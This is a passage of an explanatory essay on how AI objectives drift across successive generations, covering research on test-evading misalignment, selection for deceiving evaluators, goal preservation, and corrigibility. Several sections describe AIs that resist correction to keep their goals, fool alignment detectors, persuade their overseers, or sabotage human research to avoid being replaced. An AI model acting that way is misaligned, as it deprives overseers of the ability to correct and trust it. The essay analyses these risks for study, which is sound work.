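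The visible component is still certain to cross the limit eventually. *Martingales and first passage times of AR(1) sequences* (2007) gives conditions under which the chance of not having crossed falls at least exponentially with time. Here the risk soon becomes almost constant, at about one in 115,000 per generation, so a lineage has a 0.9 per cent chance of crossing within 1,000 generations. If a small bias also shifts the component a tenth of a step towards the limit every generation, the component settles one step closer to the limit, and the average time to cross falls to about 37,000 generations.

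### What a crossing does to the lineage

Functional collapse can result when the component that crosses the limit is the time a machine spends maintaining its tools, because the machine may then stop working. If the component is the amount of water the machine leaves in the river, the machine and its successors keep working as before, and the result is objective loss.

A brief crossing matters less to the lineage when it affects the objective than when it affects the tools. A single generation with ruined tools can end a lineage, however rare that is. A repaired objective that crosses its limit usually comes back within a generation or two, and it spends about one generation in 77,000 outside. The harm done in that generation may be serious, but the lineage doesn't keep the changed objective. Without repair, a component has a 32 per cent chance of being outside the limit in generation 100,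 75 per cent in generation 1,000 and 92 per cent in generation 10,000.

An unbounded random walk doesn't by itself imply either kind of failure. It will eventually cross any given limit, but there may be no limit that matters. If the drifting component is the colour of the pumps, the lineage can drift a thousand steps and still build the pumps its builders wanted. Even where a limit exists, it may be too far away to matter. An unrepaired component would take about a million generations to reach a limit 1,000 steps away.

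The walk is certain to pass close to its starting point again if there are one or two hidden components, although the average wait is infinite. With three or more, it may never return. Showing that drift will ruin an objective therefore requires knowing which components matter, how far they can safely move, and how many generations the lineage will last.

### Changes that slip past the tests

Wider testing might reveal the hidden components, but the tests may remain imperfect. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine that case in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* Under their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, an AI system that starts out *aligned* (with the goals its developers specified) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment, as long as their measures of it are fixed and unreliable. Developers correct the misaligned systems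 they catch, while the ones they miss stay in use and become more common.

Suppose each aligned system has a 1 per cent chance per generation of becoming misaligned, tests catch 90 per cent of these cases at once, and developers replace the failures with aligned systems. No test ever detects the other 10 per cent. The aligned share then shrinks by 0.1 per cent per generation and halves in about 690 generations. Catching 99 per cent of cases would delay the halving tenfold, to about 6,900 generations, but wouldn't prevent it.

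Correction can also make tests less accurate. In a toy model of training by Clymer and colleagues, a detector scores the system's alignment, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. It can do this by making the system more aligned or by making the detector score it too highly. Each correction does some of both, so small shifts towards misalignment build up while the score rises. The researchers note that the model does not account for detectors that rely on information the system needs for its work. Distorting that information to fool the detector may also make the system less capable.

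The hypothesis needs a reason why random changes should lead away from alignment. Clymer and colleagues first compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room, an unusual arrangement that random motion tends to destroy. They then object that misalignment that stays hidden from every test is unusual too. The argument works only if there are far more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, if training can move a system from one to the other without a loss of performance, and if long training tends to leave the system in the larger group. As far as they know, nobody has tested these claims.

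Selection also works in the other direction, because systems that drift quickly are more likely to get caught. In a simulation of 10,000 agents with different rates of drift, the fast drifters disappeared first, and the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of time, losing about as much between steps 10 and 20 as it would between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This result depended on the initial population containing plenty of slow drifters. When they were scarce, misaligned agents had time to get past the tests before the drift slowed down. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, but that it is too early to say whether it will hold for more capable systems.

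### Objectives that replicate faster

The changes in objective considered so far either don't affect how fast a machine replicates or slow it slightly. But a machine that makes fewer pumps can build its successors sooner, just as the RNA that shed its genes was copied faster. Selection then pushes the objective in one direction, toward fewer pumps.

Suppose a variant leaves 1 per cent more successors per generation than the original. The ratio of variants to originals grows by a factor of 1.01 each time, so starting from one in a million, it reaches parity after

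ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations

For most of that time the variant would be hard to notice. After 1,000 generations there would still be 48 originals for every variant. Once the numbers are equal, variants would outnumber originals a hundred to one after only about 460 more generations.

A new variant may die out before it can spread. If the number of successors each machine leaves follows a Poisson distribution, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of establishing itself. In a population of a million, a neutral variant has one chance in a million of taking over. Favourable changes therefore spread about 20,000 times as often as neutral ones that arise at the same rate. A larger population leaves the pace of neutral drift unchanged but speeds up directed drift, because it produces more variants for selection to act on.

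*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the values of living things to selection of this kind. Organisms that failed to survive, grow and reproduce disappeared, leaving those whose inherited values helped them do so. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) extends the reasoning to AI systems, arguing that competitors will probably displace any AI that doesn't value its own fitness (its success in spreading) above everything else.

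How soon this would happen depends on how much growth the machines give up for their other values. If a machine gives up 1 per cent of its growth to make pumps, a rare variant that makes none can catch up in 1,390 generations. If it gives up 0.001 per cent, catching up takes about 1.4 million generations. The argument also assumes that reproduction depends on the machines' own efforts, but people still decide which AI systems to copy and run.

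Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this situation. AIs design their successors, and people determine each AI's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive. Harris shows that fitness can fall forever if each AI designs one slightly worse successor. But fitness converges on the highest value the AIs can reach if that value is finite and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Locked copies preserve past gains, and selection multiplies the best of them.

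Human control over reproduction doesn't make this outcome safe, because if deceiving the evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both. Suppose two AIs are equally capable, but one gets 1 per cent more computing power because it misleads the people who judge it. The misleading AI has the same advantage as the variant that makes fewer pumps, so it would spread at the same rate.

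Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined computational task rather than on human judgment. This removes the reward for deceiving human judges, but any part of the objective that the task doesn't measure no longer affects reproduction and can drift. Harris also notes that if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome may be terrible even when almost every program is close to the maximum.

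Directed drift can happen without competition between machines. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "goal drift" for AIs ending up with goals that humans would not endorse. It describes one way this can happen, *intrinsification*, in which a learner comes to value for its own sake something that used to accompany success. For example, if a machine always needs copper to build pumps, learning might reinforce collecting copper until the machine keeps collecting it even when nobody needs pumps.

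### What survives repeated succession

*Value drift threat models*, an online post, applies similar reasoning to a single line of AIs that design their own successors. *Value drift threat models* imagines a highly capable AI whose values are a collection of many learned tendencies, which it calls shards. One of them happens to be care for humans. The argument that this care will nevertheless disappear has four premises:

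1. The AI builds successors, because its training rewarded building tools and thinking about how to think better, and it keeps these habits.
2. No successor inherits the whole collection unchanged. Some values carry over, others change, and new ones appear, such as caring about the first AI.
3. The environment rewards certain properties in every generation, whatever else an AI values. They include seeking power, building tools and increasing intelligence.
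4. Care for humans has no such support. Each successor has a different concept of what it means, and once the AIs are powerful enough, nothing outside them can reliably push them back towards it.

The post concludes that the process continues until only the properties preserved through every succession remain.

Suppose each succession has a 1 per cent chance of losing any given value. A value that nothing restores is certain to disappear eventually, like a lineage with a constant risk of a fatal fault. If the environment has a 50 per cent chance of restoring a lost property in each generation, that property is present in about 98 per cent of generations, however long the line continues. The conclusion is a little too strong, because a property that is sometimes lost can still last if something restores it. The third and fourth premises amount to the claim that the environment restores the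 desire for power but not the care for humans.

Much depends on the second premise, and the post gives several reasons for it. People writing moral philosophy often leave out things they care about, such as fun, because these are hard to justify on paper. An AI designing a successor might likewise consult only some of its values. A few strong values might also have most of the influence. If each of 1,000 values had influence inversely proportional to its rank, the top ten would have 39 per cent of the total. Other values might depend on a way of thinking that a more intelligent successor no longer shares.

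One reply is that an AI that cares about humans has a reason to make sure its successor does too. The post accepts that the AI might notice the change and stop it. But the AI might also see the change as moral progress, or be unable to stop, like an addict. Deliberate preservation could make losses very rare, and Forethought's *AGI and lock in* claims that advanced AI will make it possible to preserve detailed statements of values far into the future without losing any information. However, even a perfectly preserved statement can change meaning if successors understand its words differently, which is the worry behind the fourth premise.

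One reader of the post thinks this stability is likely only for an AI's most central goal, and not guaranteed even there. If care for humans is one value among a thousand, such stability offers it little protection. Another points out that an AI could change its values without building a successor, because a rapid and permanent change in its surroundings would force it to apply old values to unfamiliar cases.

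The fourth premise applies only to AIs that people can no longer correct. While people can still correct an AI, they can provide the missing repair for any loss they can detect. The argument also includes no rates, so we can't use it to estimate whether the losses would take ten successions or ten million.

An objective may sometimes appear to drift when it has stayed the same. A commenter on the post notes that as an AI gets better at pursuing the objective it already had, its behavior can look less and less directed at the goal its makers intended.

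### Getting better at the wrong thing

In the model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, individuals choose between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds with probability p and the other succeeds if it doesn't, and only individuals that chose the successful action reproduce. A lineage that always chose the first action would die out the first time it failed. Growth over the long run is fastest when the share f of individuals choosing it equals p. For any other share, the loss in growth per generation is

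R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao change p from 0.4 to 0.6 and ask how quickly the population adapts if one individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best share. In their simulations, selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99 per cent of the loss. When the other individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, it took 22 generations. When they also tried out variants of themselves and an evaluator picked the best for further learning, it took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

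The evaluator in those simulations had the correct target share. Lo and Zhao prove that if the target is wrong, the lineage approaches it as fast as it would have approached the correct one, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. With the same settings and a target of 0.5, the lineage covers 99 per cent of the distance to the target in about 11 generations with one variant, and in six or seven with ten. The lineage improves at first, with R falling from 0.081 to 0.020, and then stops improving.

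A worse target can leave the lineage worse off than when it started. If the evaluator's target is 0.9, the lineage moves up from 0.4 and continues past the best value of 0.6. By the end, R is 0.31, almost four times its starting value, even though the evaluator recorded progress in every generation. A developer who looked only at real growth would have seen an improvement first and the damage later.

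Selection can still correct the population, because the small lineage that kept the right share grows faster than the rest. The correction is slowest when the target is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.5, the small lineage needs about 460 generations to make up half the population. With a target of 0.59, its advantage is about 0.02 per cent per generation, and it needs about 44,000 generations. A lineage with either wrong target reaches that target within a few dozen generations.

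Selection can correct a mistake only if some individuals have kept the right behaviour and the mistake slows reproduction. An evaluator that sets the wrong target for how much water to leave in the river may not slow reproduction. Machines that leave too little water then replicate as fast as those that leave enough, so selection never corrects the mistake.

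## Successors built to keep the objective

A pump-making machine that drains the river can keep replicating indefinitely, because neither selection nor its builders' tests act on the fault. But suppose the machine can predict what a successor would do, and chooses the design that would best serve its own objective. If that objective includes leaving water in the river, the machine will reject any design it expects to drain the river. Each generation then checks the design of the next.

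An *agent* here is a machine that predicts the results of each option and chooses the one that scores best by its objective. Words such as "prefer" and "trust" are shorthand for how it chooses.

### Why an agent would protect its objective

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their objectives, even if nobody designed them to. An agent that can improve itself first needs to settle what counts as an improvement. A talk on the paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing machine that is also supposed to play checkers and has to weigh one game against the other to decide what to do next. It can record such weights in a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to put their goals in this form and then guard both the function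 and the instruments that measure it.

An agent guards its objective because it judges a proposed change to that objective by the one it has now. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot that values only chess and resists a change that would make it value checkers too. If it plays ten games of chess a day now, and would play six of chess and four of checkers after the change, it counts a loss of four games and refuses. It would rate the new day highly after the change, but it makes the decision while it still values only chess.

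If the change comes with a faster computer, so that the robot would play 12 games of chess and 8 of checkers, the robot accepts, because 12 games of chess is more than the 10 it would play otherwise. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* gives similar exceptions, such as a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. So an agent resists a change to its objective unless accepting the change would serve its current objective better.

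The argument holds only if the agent has goals about the future that are definite enough to compare outcomes, can tell which changes would alter those goals, and controls whether the changes happen. An AI whose developers decide when to retrain it doesn't meet the third condition, whatever its goals. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because an agent can have a reason to keep its objective without knowing how to build a successor that shares it.

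### One flaw or a billion small risks

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that accept a successor only if they can prove it safe. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, an online post about their paper, the purpose of something like proof is to avoid a significant new and independent chance of catastrophe at every self-modification, not to achieve absolute safety.

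An AI that modifies itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its objective each time, will almost certainly corrupt it. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent requires a risk of about one in 100 billion per modification. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, because even 95 per cent confidence in it would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

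If the AI instead proves every modification safe from the same axioms, the main risk is that those axioms are wrong. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they misdescribe the machine or its goal, the lineage has about a 95 per cent chance of keeping its objective, whether it makes ten modifications or a billion, because later modifications rely on the same assumptions as the first. The computer may also make mistakes when checking proofs, but at one undetected mistake per 10¹⁵ checks, a billion modifications add only one in a million to the risk.

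Even without proof, small risks don't add up to a large one if each version is enough better than the last at checking its successor. A later version may also repair an earlier one's mistake. But both require the later versions to still be working towards the original objective, because a more skilful agent with a corrupted objective will use its skill to keep the corrupted one.

### Why an agent can't prove its equal safe

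Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent works in a formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action serves its goal. Now it considers building a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. It can't check every action the successor will ever take, because a parent that could work all that out in advance would have little use for a more capable successor. So it has to argue in general terms:

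1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will serve the goal.

The agent can't establish step 2. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system like T, strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, can prove "if T proves S, then S", it can also prove S. This holds even when S is false. Let S be "0 = 1". If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove it for this one, and would then also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove step 2 in general.

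This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent relies on T for everything it does, yet it can't complete the argument for approving a successor that relies on T in the same way, even though it has found no fault in the successor.

One partial solution gives the parent a stronger system than its successor. Adding to T an axiom that whatever T proves is true gives a stronger system, T₁. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. Adding the same kind of axiom about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. A lineage that starts with T₁₀₀ can have 100 approved generations, but each reasons in a weaker system than its parent, much as the tails of memory cells shrink in Ellery's machines. The last generation cannot approve a successor.

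The researcher Benja Fallenstein avoided the visible countdown by having the agent reason about an unspecified number of remaining steps, k, and accept a successor whose proofs hold for k − 1. Neither agent fixes the value of k, so both can use the same system, but the trust still covers only a finite number of steps.

An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button, and it can prove that its successor will make sure this happens. The agent then doesn't need to press the button itself. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*. A sound method has to let an agent trust its successor without letting every generation put off the task.

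### Trust without proofs

Real agents mostly reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch some results for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if agents that have them aren't motivated to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

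Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy at the outset, with a response to every observation it might make. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and does equally well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The result is easy to prove because the agent makes all its choices at once, which avoids the hard part of trusting a later self whose decisions it can't predict. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses each response separately. Such an agent can get stuck on the lower-paying option. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then has to press again. It knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing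 for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability p, pressing green is worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is below one third. It would then gain by turning itself into an agent that chooses a complete policy.

The second theorem assumes that such cases do not occur, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try weaker assumptions, such as limiting each self-modification to a single response. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online follow-up, claims that for an agent that learns over time, one of these assumptions needs to hold only approximately, with a gap that shrinks to zero on average.

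Even a perfect theorem of this kind would not rule out every change. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent to doing so, and it will be indifferent to any modification that affects only things its objective omits. For example, an agent whose objective covers pumps but not the river can trust a successor that drains the river.

### What a proof leaves out

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that any attacker who could invert his encryption system could also factor a certain large number, which is believed to be very hard. Cryptographers called the system provably secure. But an attacker who can get the owner to decrypt a few specially chosen messages can factor the number from the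 answers. Rabin's proof was still correct, because it covered only attackers who couldn't get messages decrypted this way.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point about machines in the physical world, where claims about future performance are always estimates. In its example, an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is far less useful than a guarantee that it never will. The post argues that probably no one can provide such a guarantee.

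The objection is much stronger against a proof that new software will leave enough water in a river than against a proof about the change to the software itself. A computer chip is close to the deterministic device that the mathematics describes, but a proof about the river requires somebody to define "enough" and model the river. Every successor that passes the proof inherits any mistakes in that definition or model.

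### Voting among copies, then training

In his essay *Reliability amplification* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a scheme for training successive AIs, starting from agents that sometimes fail. Many copies of the current AI work together on problems too hard for one copy, developers train a new AI to do what the group did, and copies of the new AI form the next group. This tends to make errors more common, because one bad decision can ruin the work of a group that relies on many separate decisions. Christiano proposes to counter this by drawing several versions of the AI independently and taking a majority vote.

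We can write this as a race within each generation. Let e be the chance that the current AI makes a bad decision. If the group needs ten good decisions, it fails with probability

h = 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰

which is about 10e when e is small. A perfect vote among three independent groups reduces this to 3h² − 2h³. Training then adds some new error, t, so the next generation's rate is

e(n+1) = t + 3h² − 2h³

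If training adds an error rate t of 0.05 per cent, a lineage that starts at an error rate of 0.2 per cent settles at 0.061 per cent. One that starts at 0.4 per cent rises to 0.50, 0.75, 1.5, 5.6 and 41 per cent in successive generations, after which practically every decision is bad. The starting rate that separates these two outcomes is about 0.29 per cent. If training adds more than about 0.086 per cent, repair fails to contain the errors at any starting rate.

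Using five groups instead of three reduces errors much further. The error rate in the lineage that started at 0.4 per cent falls to 0.11 per cent and then to about 0.05, and training can add up to 0.42 per cent before repair can no longer contain the errors. This vote adds no errors of its own, so the limit comes from training. In von Neumann's design, noise in the voting gates limits what any amount of voting can achieve.

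The main objection is that AIs with the same training tend to fail together, and voting can't remove failures that all the groups share. Combining decisions raises the parent's error rate, e, tenfold, so if a tenth of the failures are shared, about 0.1 × 10e, or e, gets through. Each generation then keeps roughly all of its parent's errors and adds new ones. If 5 per cent were shared, only e/2 would get through, and the error rate could still level off. Developers would therefore have to make the versions differ in how they fail, and it isn't obvious how to do that when each version learns to imitate the same predecessor.

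Some inputs may also make every version fail. Christiano treats making such inputs rarer as a separate problem, called *security amplification*. Voting also works only if good answers can match. Three good plans for an aqueduct may have hardly a sentence in common, so the scheme has to break the work into steps small enough to vote on.

### An agent that helps correct itself

Christiano's other proposal, in *Corrigibility* (2017), concerns what the agent tries to copy. He notes that an agent generally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of its overseers' preferences, the distortion will persist or get worse. A *corrigible* agent, which accepts correction and helps its overseers find its faults, prefers successors that share the overseers' preferences, even if its own differ. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseers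 would rather have a better approximation than a worse one. Christiano concludes that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time, and that developers can aim for a "broad basin" instead of an exact target.

The basin's width depends on how quickly repair weakens as the agent accepts less correction. Let x be the agent's distance from full corrigibility, and suppose it accepts no correction at x = 10. In each generation, overseers remove a fraction 0.2 × (1 − x/10) of x, and training adds a constant b to x. The amount removed, 0.2x(1 − x/10), is small when there is little to correct, peaks at 0.5 when x = 5, and falls to zero at x = 10.

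If b is 0.3, repair and error balance at distances of 1.8 and 8.2. A lineage that starts at 8 moves back to 1.8, while one that starts at 8.5 keeps moving away. If b is above 0.5, there is no basin, and even a perfectly corrigible first agent has descendants that refuse correction. Christiano is thus claiming that training can start a lineage well inside the edge of the basin and that b is small. Nobody has measured the starting distance or b for a line of AIs that build their own successors.

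Goal preservation works against the basin of attraction around corrigibility. An agent with any other strong objective has a reason to resist correction, since correction might remove that objective, so corrigibility has to outweigh the agent's other objectives in every generation. The agent may also misunderstand what it should defer to. If it has learned to seek recorded approval instead of its overseers' considered judgment, it will "correct" itself and its successors towards whatever earns approval, and it could look highly corrigible while doing so.

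The task may also get harder at each step, because a more capable successor has more ways to go wrong and its overseers understand less of what it does. In the model, b would rise or the 0.2 would fall. A defender can reply that the parent has become more capable too, and that small changes elsewhere in the successor's objective may not matter as long as it still accepts correction. How closely the objectives must match is an open question, and much of the disagreement about whether drift is dangerous depends on it.

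### A reference that moves with the lineage

An agent that judges its successor by its own current objective has the same problem as the lathes that copied their steel gauges. If the agent's objective has already shifted by three steps, a successor with the same shifted objective would pass inspection, and one that happened to have the original objective would fail because its objective differs from the agent's by three steps.

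Such an agent can repair only the errors its own generation adds. Suppose each new error has a standard deviation of one step and the agent removes 90 per cent of it. The deviation is still an unrepaired random walk, with steps a tenth as long. Compare this with a much weaker kind of repair that removes only 10 per cent of the deviation in each generation but measures it from the original objective:

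| Generation | Parent removes 90% of each new error | Outside reference removes 10% of the total deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 step | 2.3 steps |
| 1,000 | 3.2 steps | 2.3 steps |
| 10,000 | 10 steps | 2.3 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 100 steps | 2.3 steps |

The careful parent's lineage does better than the lineage with the outside reference for about the first 530 generations, and worse after that. It takes about 10,000 generations on average to move 10 steps from the original, while the lineage with the outside reference takes 115,000. A lineage that used both kinds of repair would settle at about 0.23 steps from the original.

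More careful parents delay the crossing but don't prevent it. If they removed 99 per cent of each new error, the lineage would last about a million generations instead of 10,000. That would be long enough for most purposes, so an inherited reference can still be useful. But the calculation assumes that the parent can see every component of its successor's objective and that its mistakes have no preferred direction. If the parent misses an error of a hundredth of a step in the same direction each generation, the lineage moves 10 steps in 1,000 generations.

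### The price of an outside reference

A lineage could keep a sealed copy of its first agent and restart it in each generation to judge the latest design. It could also check each design against a written statement of the objective, or have people review it. Any of these references can be wrong, and a lineage that repairs itself against a wrong reference settles on the wrong objective.

Suppose the outside reference is five steps from the builders' intended objective. With 10 per cent repair, the lineage typically ends up 5.5 steps off. A lineage that starts from the right objective and relies on careful parents takes about 3,000 generations to drift that far. If the builders need only 1,000 generations, they would do better without the reference. A wrong reference also moves every line of descent in the same direction, whereas lines that follow their own parents drift in different directions,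 and some stay near the start by luck.

The sealed first agent keeps its own faults indefinitely and may not understand a design a thousand generations newer. A written statement depends on how successors interpret it. People can notice that an old instruction has stopped making sense, which consulting the sealed agent or the written statement is unlikely to reveal in unfamiliar conditions. But people change their minds, and an agent can influence them.

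That influence can defeat the repair entirely, because an outside reference works only as long as the agent doesn't change it. An agent that differs from what its overseers want can close the gap by changing to match them or by persuading them to change to match it. The measured disagreement is zero in both cases. Persuading the overseers is like filing a gauge so that a bad shaft passes. Demski and colleagues count addressing this problem among the uses of their theory, because an AI that trusted its overseers, in the theory's sense, wouldn't prefer to modify them.

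### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

If passing on an objective is so hard, a sensible agent might not try. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that more capable AIs threaten the AIs that build them for the same reasons they threaten people. The reasons are that almost any goal is compatible with great ability and gives an agent reason to acquire resources and resist being shut down, and that nobody knows how to give a capable system exactly the goal they intend.

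An AI can give a successor a copy of its own *objective function*, the program that scored its performance in training. Salib explains why this seeming advantage over human developers may not help. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips gives a successor the same function. If the function rewards each machine only for the clips it makes itself, the parent has built a stronger rival for the same steel.

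The parent could avoid this by having both machines share a single score. But goal misgeneralisation may have left the parent with a goal that differs from the score. If it was rewarded for bending metal into clips, it may have learned to value the bending. A successor trained on the same score might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. It would score higher than the parent but waste metal that the parent wants bent. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned its reward by opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, and when researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

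The parent can't copy just its actual goal into a successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret. An exact copy of the AI would have the same goal, but if that goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", the copy would compete with its parent, since each would try to bend the metal itself. Faster hardware is a safer improvement, though Salib thinks even this might change an AI's priorities.

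Whether an AI improves itself therefore depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger, and to give a successor its own goals. In three of the six possible orders, it improves itself without hesitating because it can pass on its goals before it recognises the danger. Salib thinks the AI will most likely recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to pass on its goals last. Human abilities suggest the same order, since most people can follow the argument for the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. If passing on goals turned out to be easy, people could probably do it too.

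One weakness is that an agent may accept a large risk to its objective for a large enough gain, as the chess robot did. Suppose a successor would be twice as effective as its parent and has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the objective, and that a successor with any other objective is worth nothing to the parent. On average, building the successor is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times as much as not building it. An agent that maximises the average would build it, and so would every successor that kept the objective and faced the same choice. After ten rounds, the chance that the original objective survived would be only 0.6 per cent, even though each agent that held it had chosen correctly by that objective. An agent that wanted only a modest, secure supply of paper clips would be more cautious.

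An AI that remains unchanged may not be safe either. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and takes this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is equally a reason for them to improve themselves. If the AI in the example has an even chance of being scrapped, remaining unchanged is worth only half as much, and a successor that is twice as effective is worth building if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of keeping the objective.

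Salib's claim about self-centred goals is also open to doubt. Training may reward an AI only for the paper clips it makes itself. But if training often produces goals that differ from the reward, it could just as well produce the goal of having more paper clips in the world, whoever makes them, and copies with that goal wouldn't be rivals.

Even if all AIs preferred not to improve themselves, each might do so for fear that the others would. Salib expects AIs to handle this better than people, because at first there would be few of them and they might show each other their code. But he acknowledges in a note that they would have to understand that code, and an AI that can't read its own successor's goals will have trouble reading another AI's. He also suggests that AIs might stop people from building stronger systems by corrupting their data and damaging their hardware, which would mean that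 people had already lost control of some of their machines.

### Lock-in or continued drift

An agent that solved these problems could preserve its objective almost perfectly. The result would be *lock-in*, a state in which an objective persists more or less indefinitely because those who hold it can prevent any change. Forethought claims that advanced AI could preserve statements of values without loss, which would help make lock-in possible. Error-correcting codes, sealed copies and successors that check each other could also help. Lock-in would preserve any errors in the original objective, just as exact copying preserves errors in a blueprint.

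The opposing view is that drift will continue because each more capable successor poses a new problem that its parent can solve only approximately. The lineage with careful parents gives this view some support because it still drifts in a random walk, but the steps are so short that the drift may not matter over the life of any real lineage.

Competition is another reason to expect drift. Careful checking takes time, and an agent that is content with any powerful successor, whatever its objective, can skip it. Suppose careful lineages double in number every ten years and careless ones every eight. Starting from equal numbers, the careless ones outnumber the careful ones four to one after 80 years and about a thousand to one after 400. The careful agents could try to expand first and check later, but then unchecked successors would be doing the expanding.

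Selection favours whatever level of care makes a kind of agent most numerous, which may be well short of perfect preservation. It doesn't favour complete carelessness, because an agent whose successors differ from it in everything leaves none of its own kind. The favoured level of care is probably lowest where there are new resources to seize and untried designs to seize them with. Lock-in is therefore more likely if one lineage gets far ahead of the rest, or if careful agents can agree to restrain careless ones.

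## Measured drift in AI systems that modify themselves or train successors

In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and builds its own successor. No system does this without people yet, but some do much of the work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code it merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People still set the direction. When Claude agents ran a safety research project from start to finish, they designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

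Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. Anthropic describes a future in which AI systems build their successors unaided, and warns that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors ...", until people lose control. It also considers the possibility that the models will be aligned and capable enough to solve alignment problems that people haven't.

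Like the errors in Orgel's ribosomes, misalignment compounds if each generation passes on more than it inherited, and levels off if each passes on less. If one response in 10,000 is misaligned at first and each successor's rate is 1.5 times its parent's, the rate reaches 0.6 per cent after ten generations and 33 per cent after 20. Anthropic gives no figure for this ratio.

The ratio depends partly on who checks the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, but Anthropic says it has caught mistakes that human engineers had missed. It may do worse on code that Claude wrote, because the writer and the reviewer may miss the same errors.

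Researchers have looked for drift in smaller systems. When results worsen in these systems, the cause can be random drift, directed drift or one-off damage, where a single update does harm that later versions inherit but don't add to.

### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents can't combine three properties:

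- *continuous self-evolution*, in which the agents keep learning from their own interactions;
- *complete isolation*, in which no person or other outside source corrects them;
- *safety invariance*, in which they stay as well aligned with human values as they were at the start.

The proof represents the safety standard as a probability distribution, π*, over everything the agents could write. Nearly all the probability is on acceptable outputs. The agents' actual outputs in round t have the distribution P_t, and the distance between the two is

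D = Σ π*(z) ln(π*(z)/P_t(z))

where the sum runs over every possible output z. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. With only two possible outputs, it is the formula for lost growth in Lo and Zhao's model. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows without limit as the agents stop producing something the standard includes.

In each round the agents generate N examples, may filter them by their own criteria, and train on the result. Because they are isolated, each generation learns about the standard only from the one before. Wang and colleagues apply a theorem called the *data processing inequality* to this chain:

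I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

Here Θ_t stands for the agents' parameters in round t, and I is the information they carry about the standard. Processing can't add information about the standard, just as photocopying a blurred page can't recover its missing letters.

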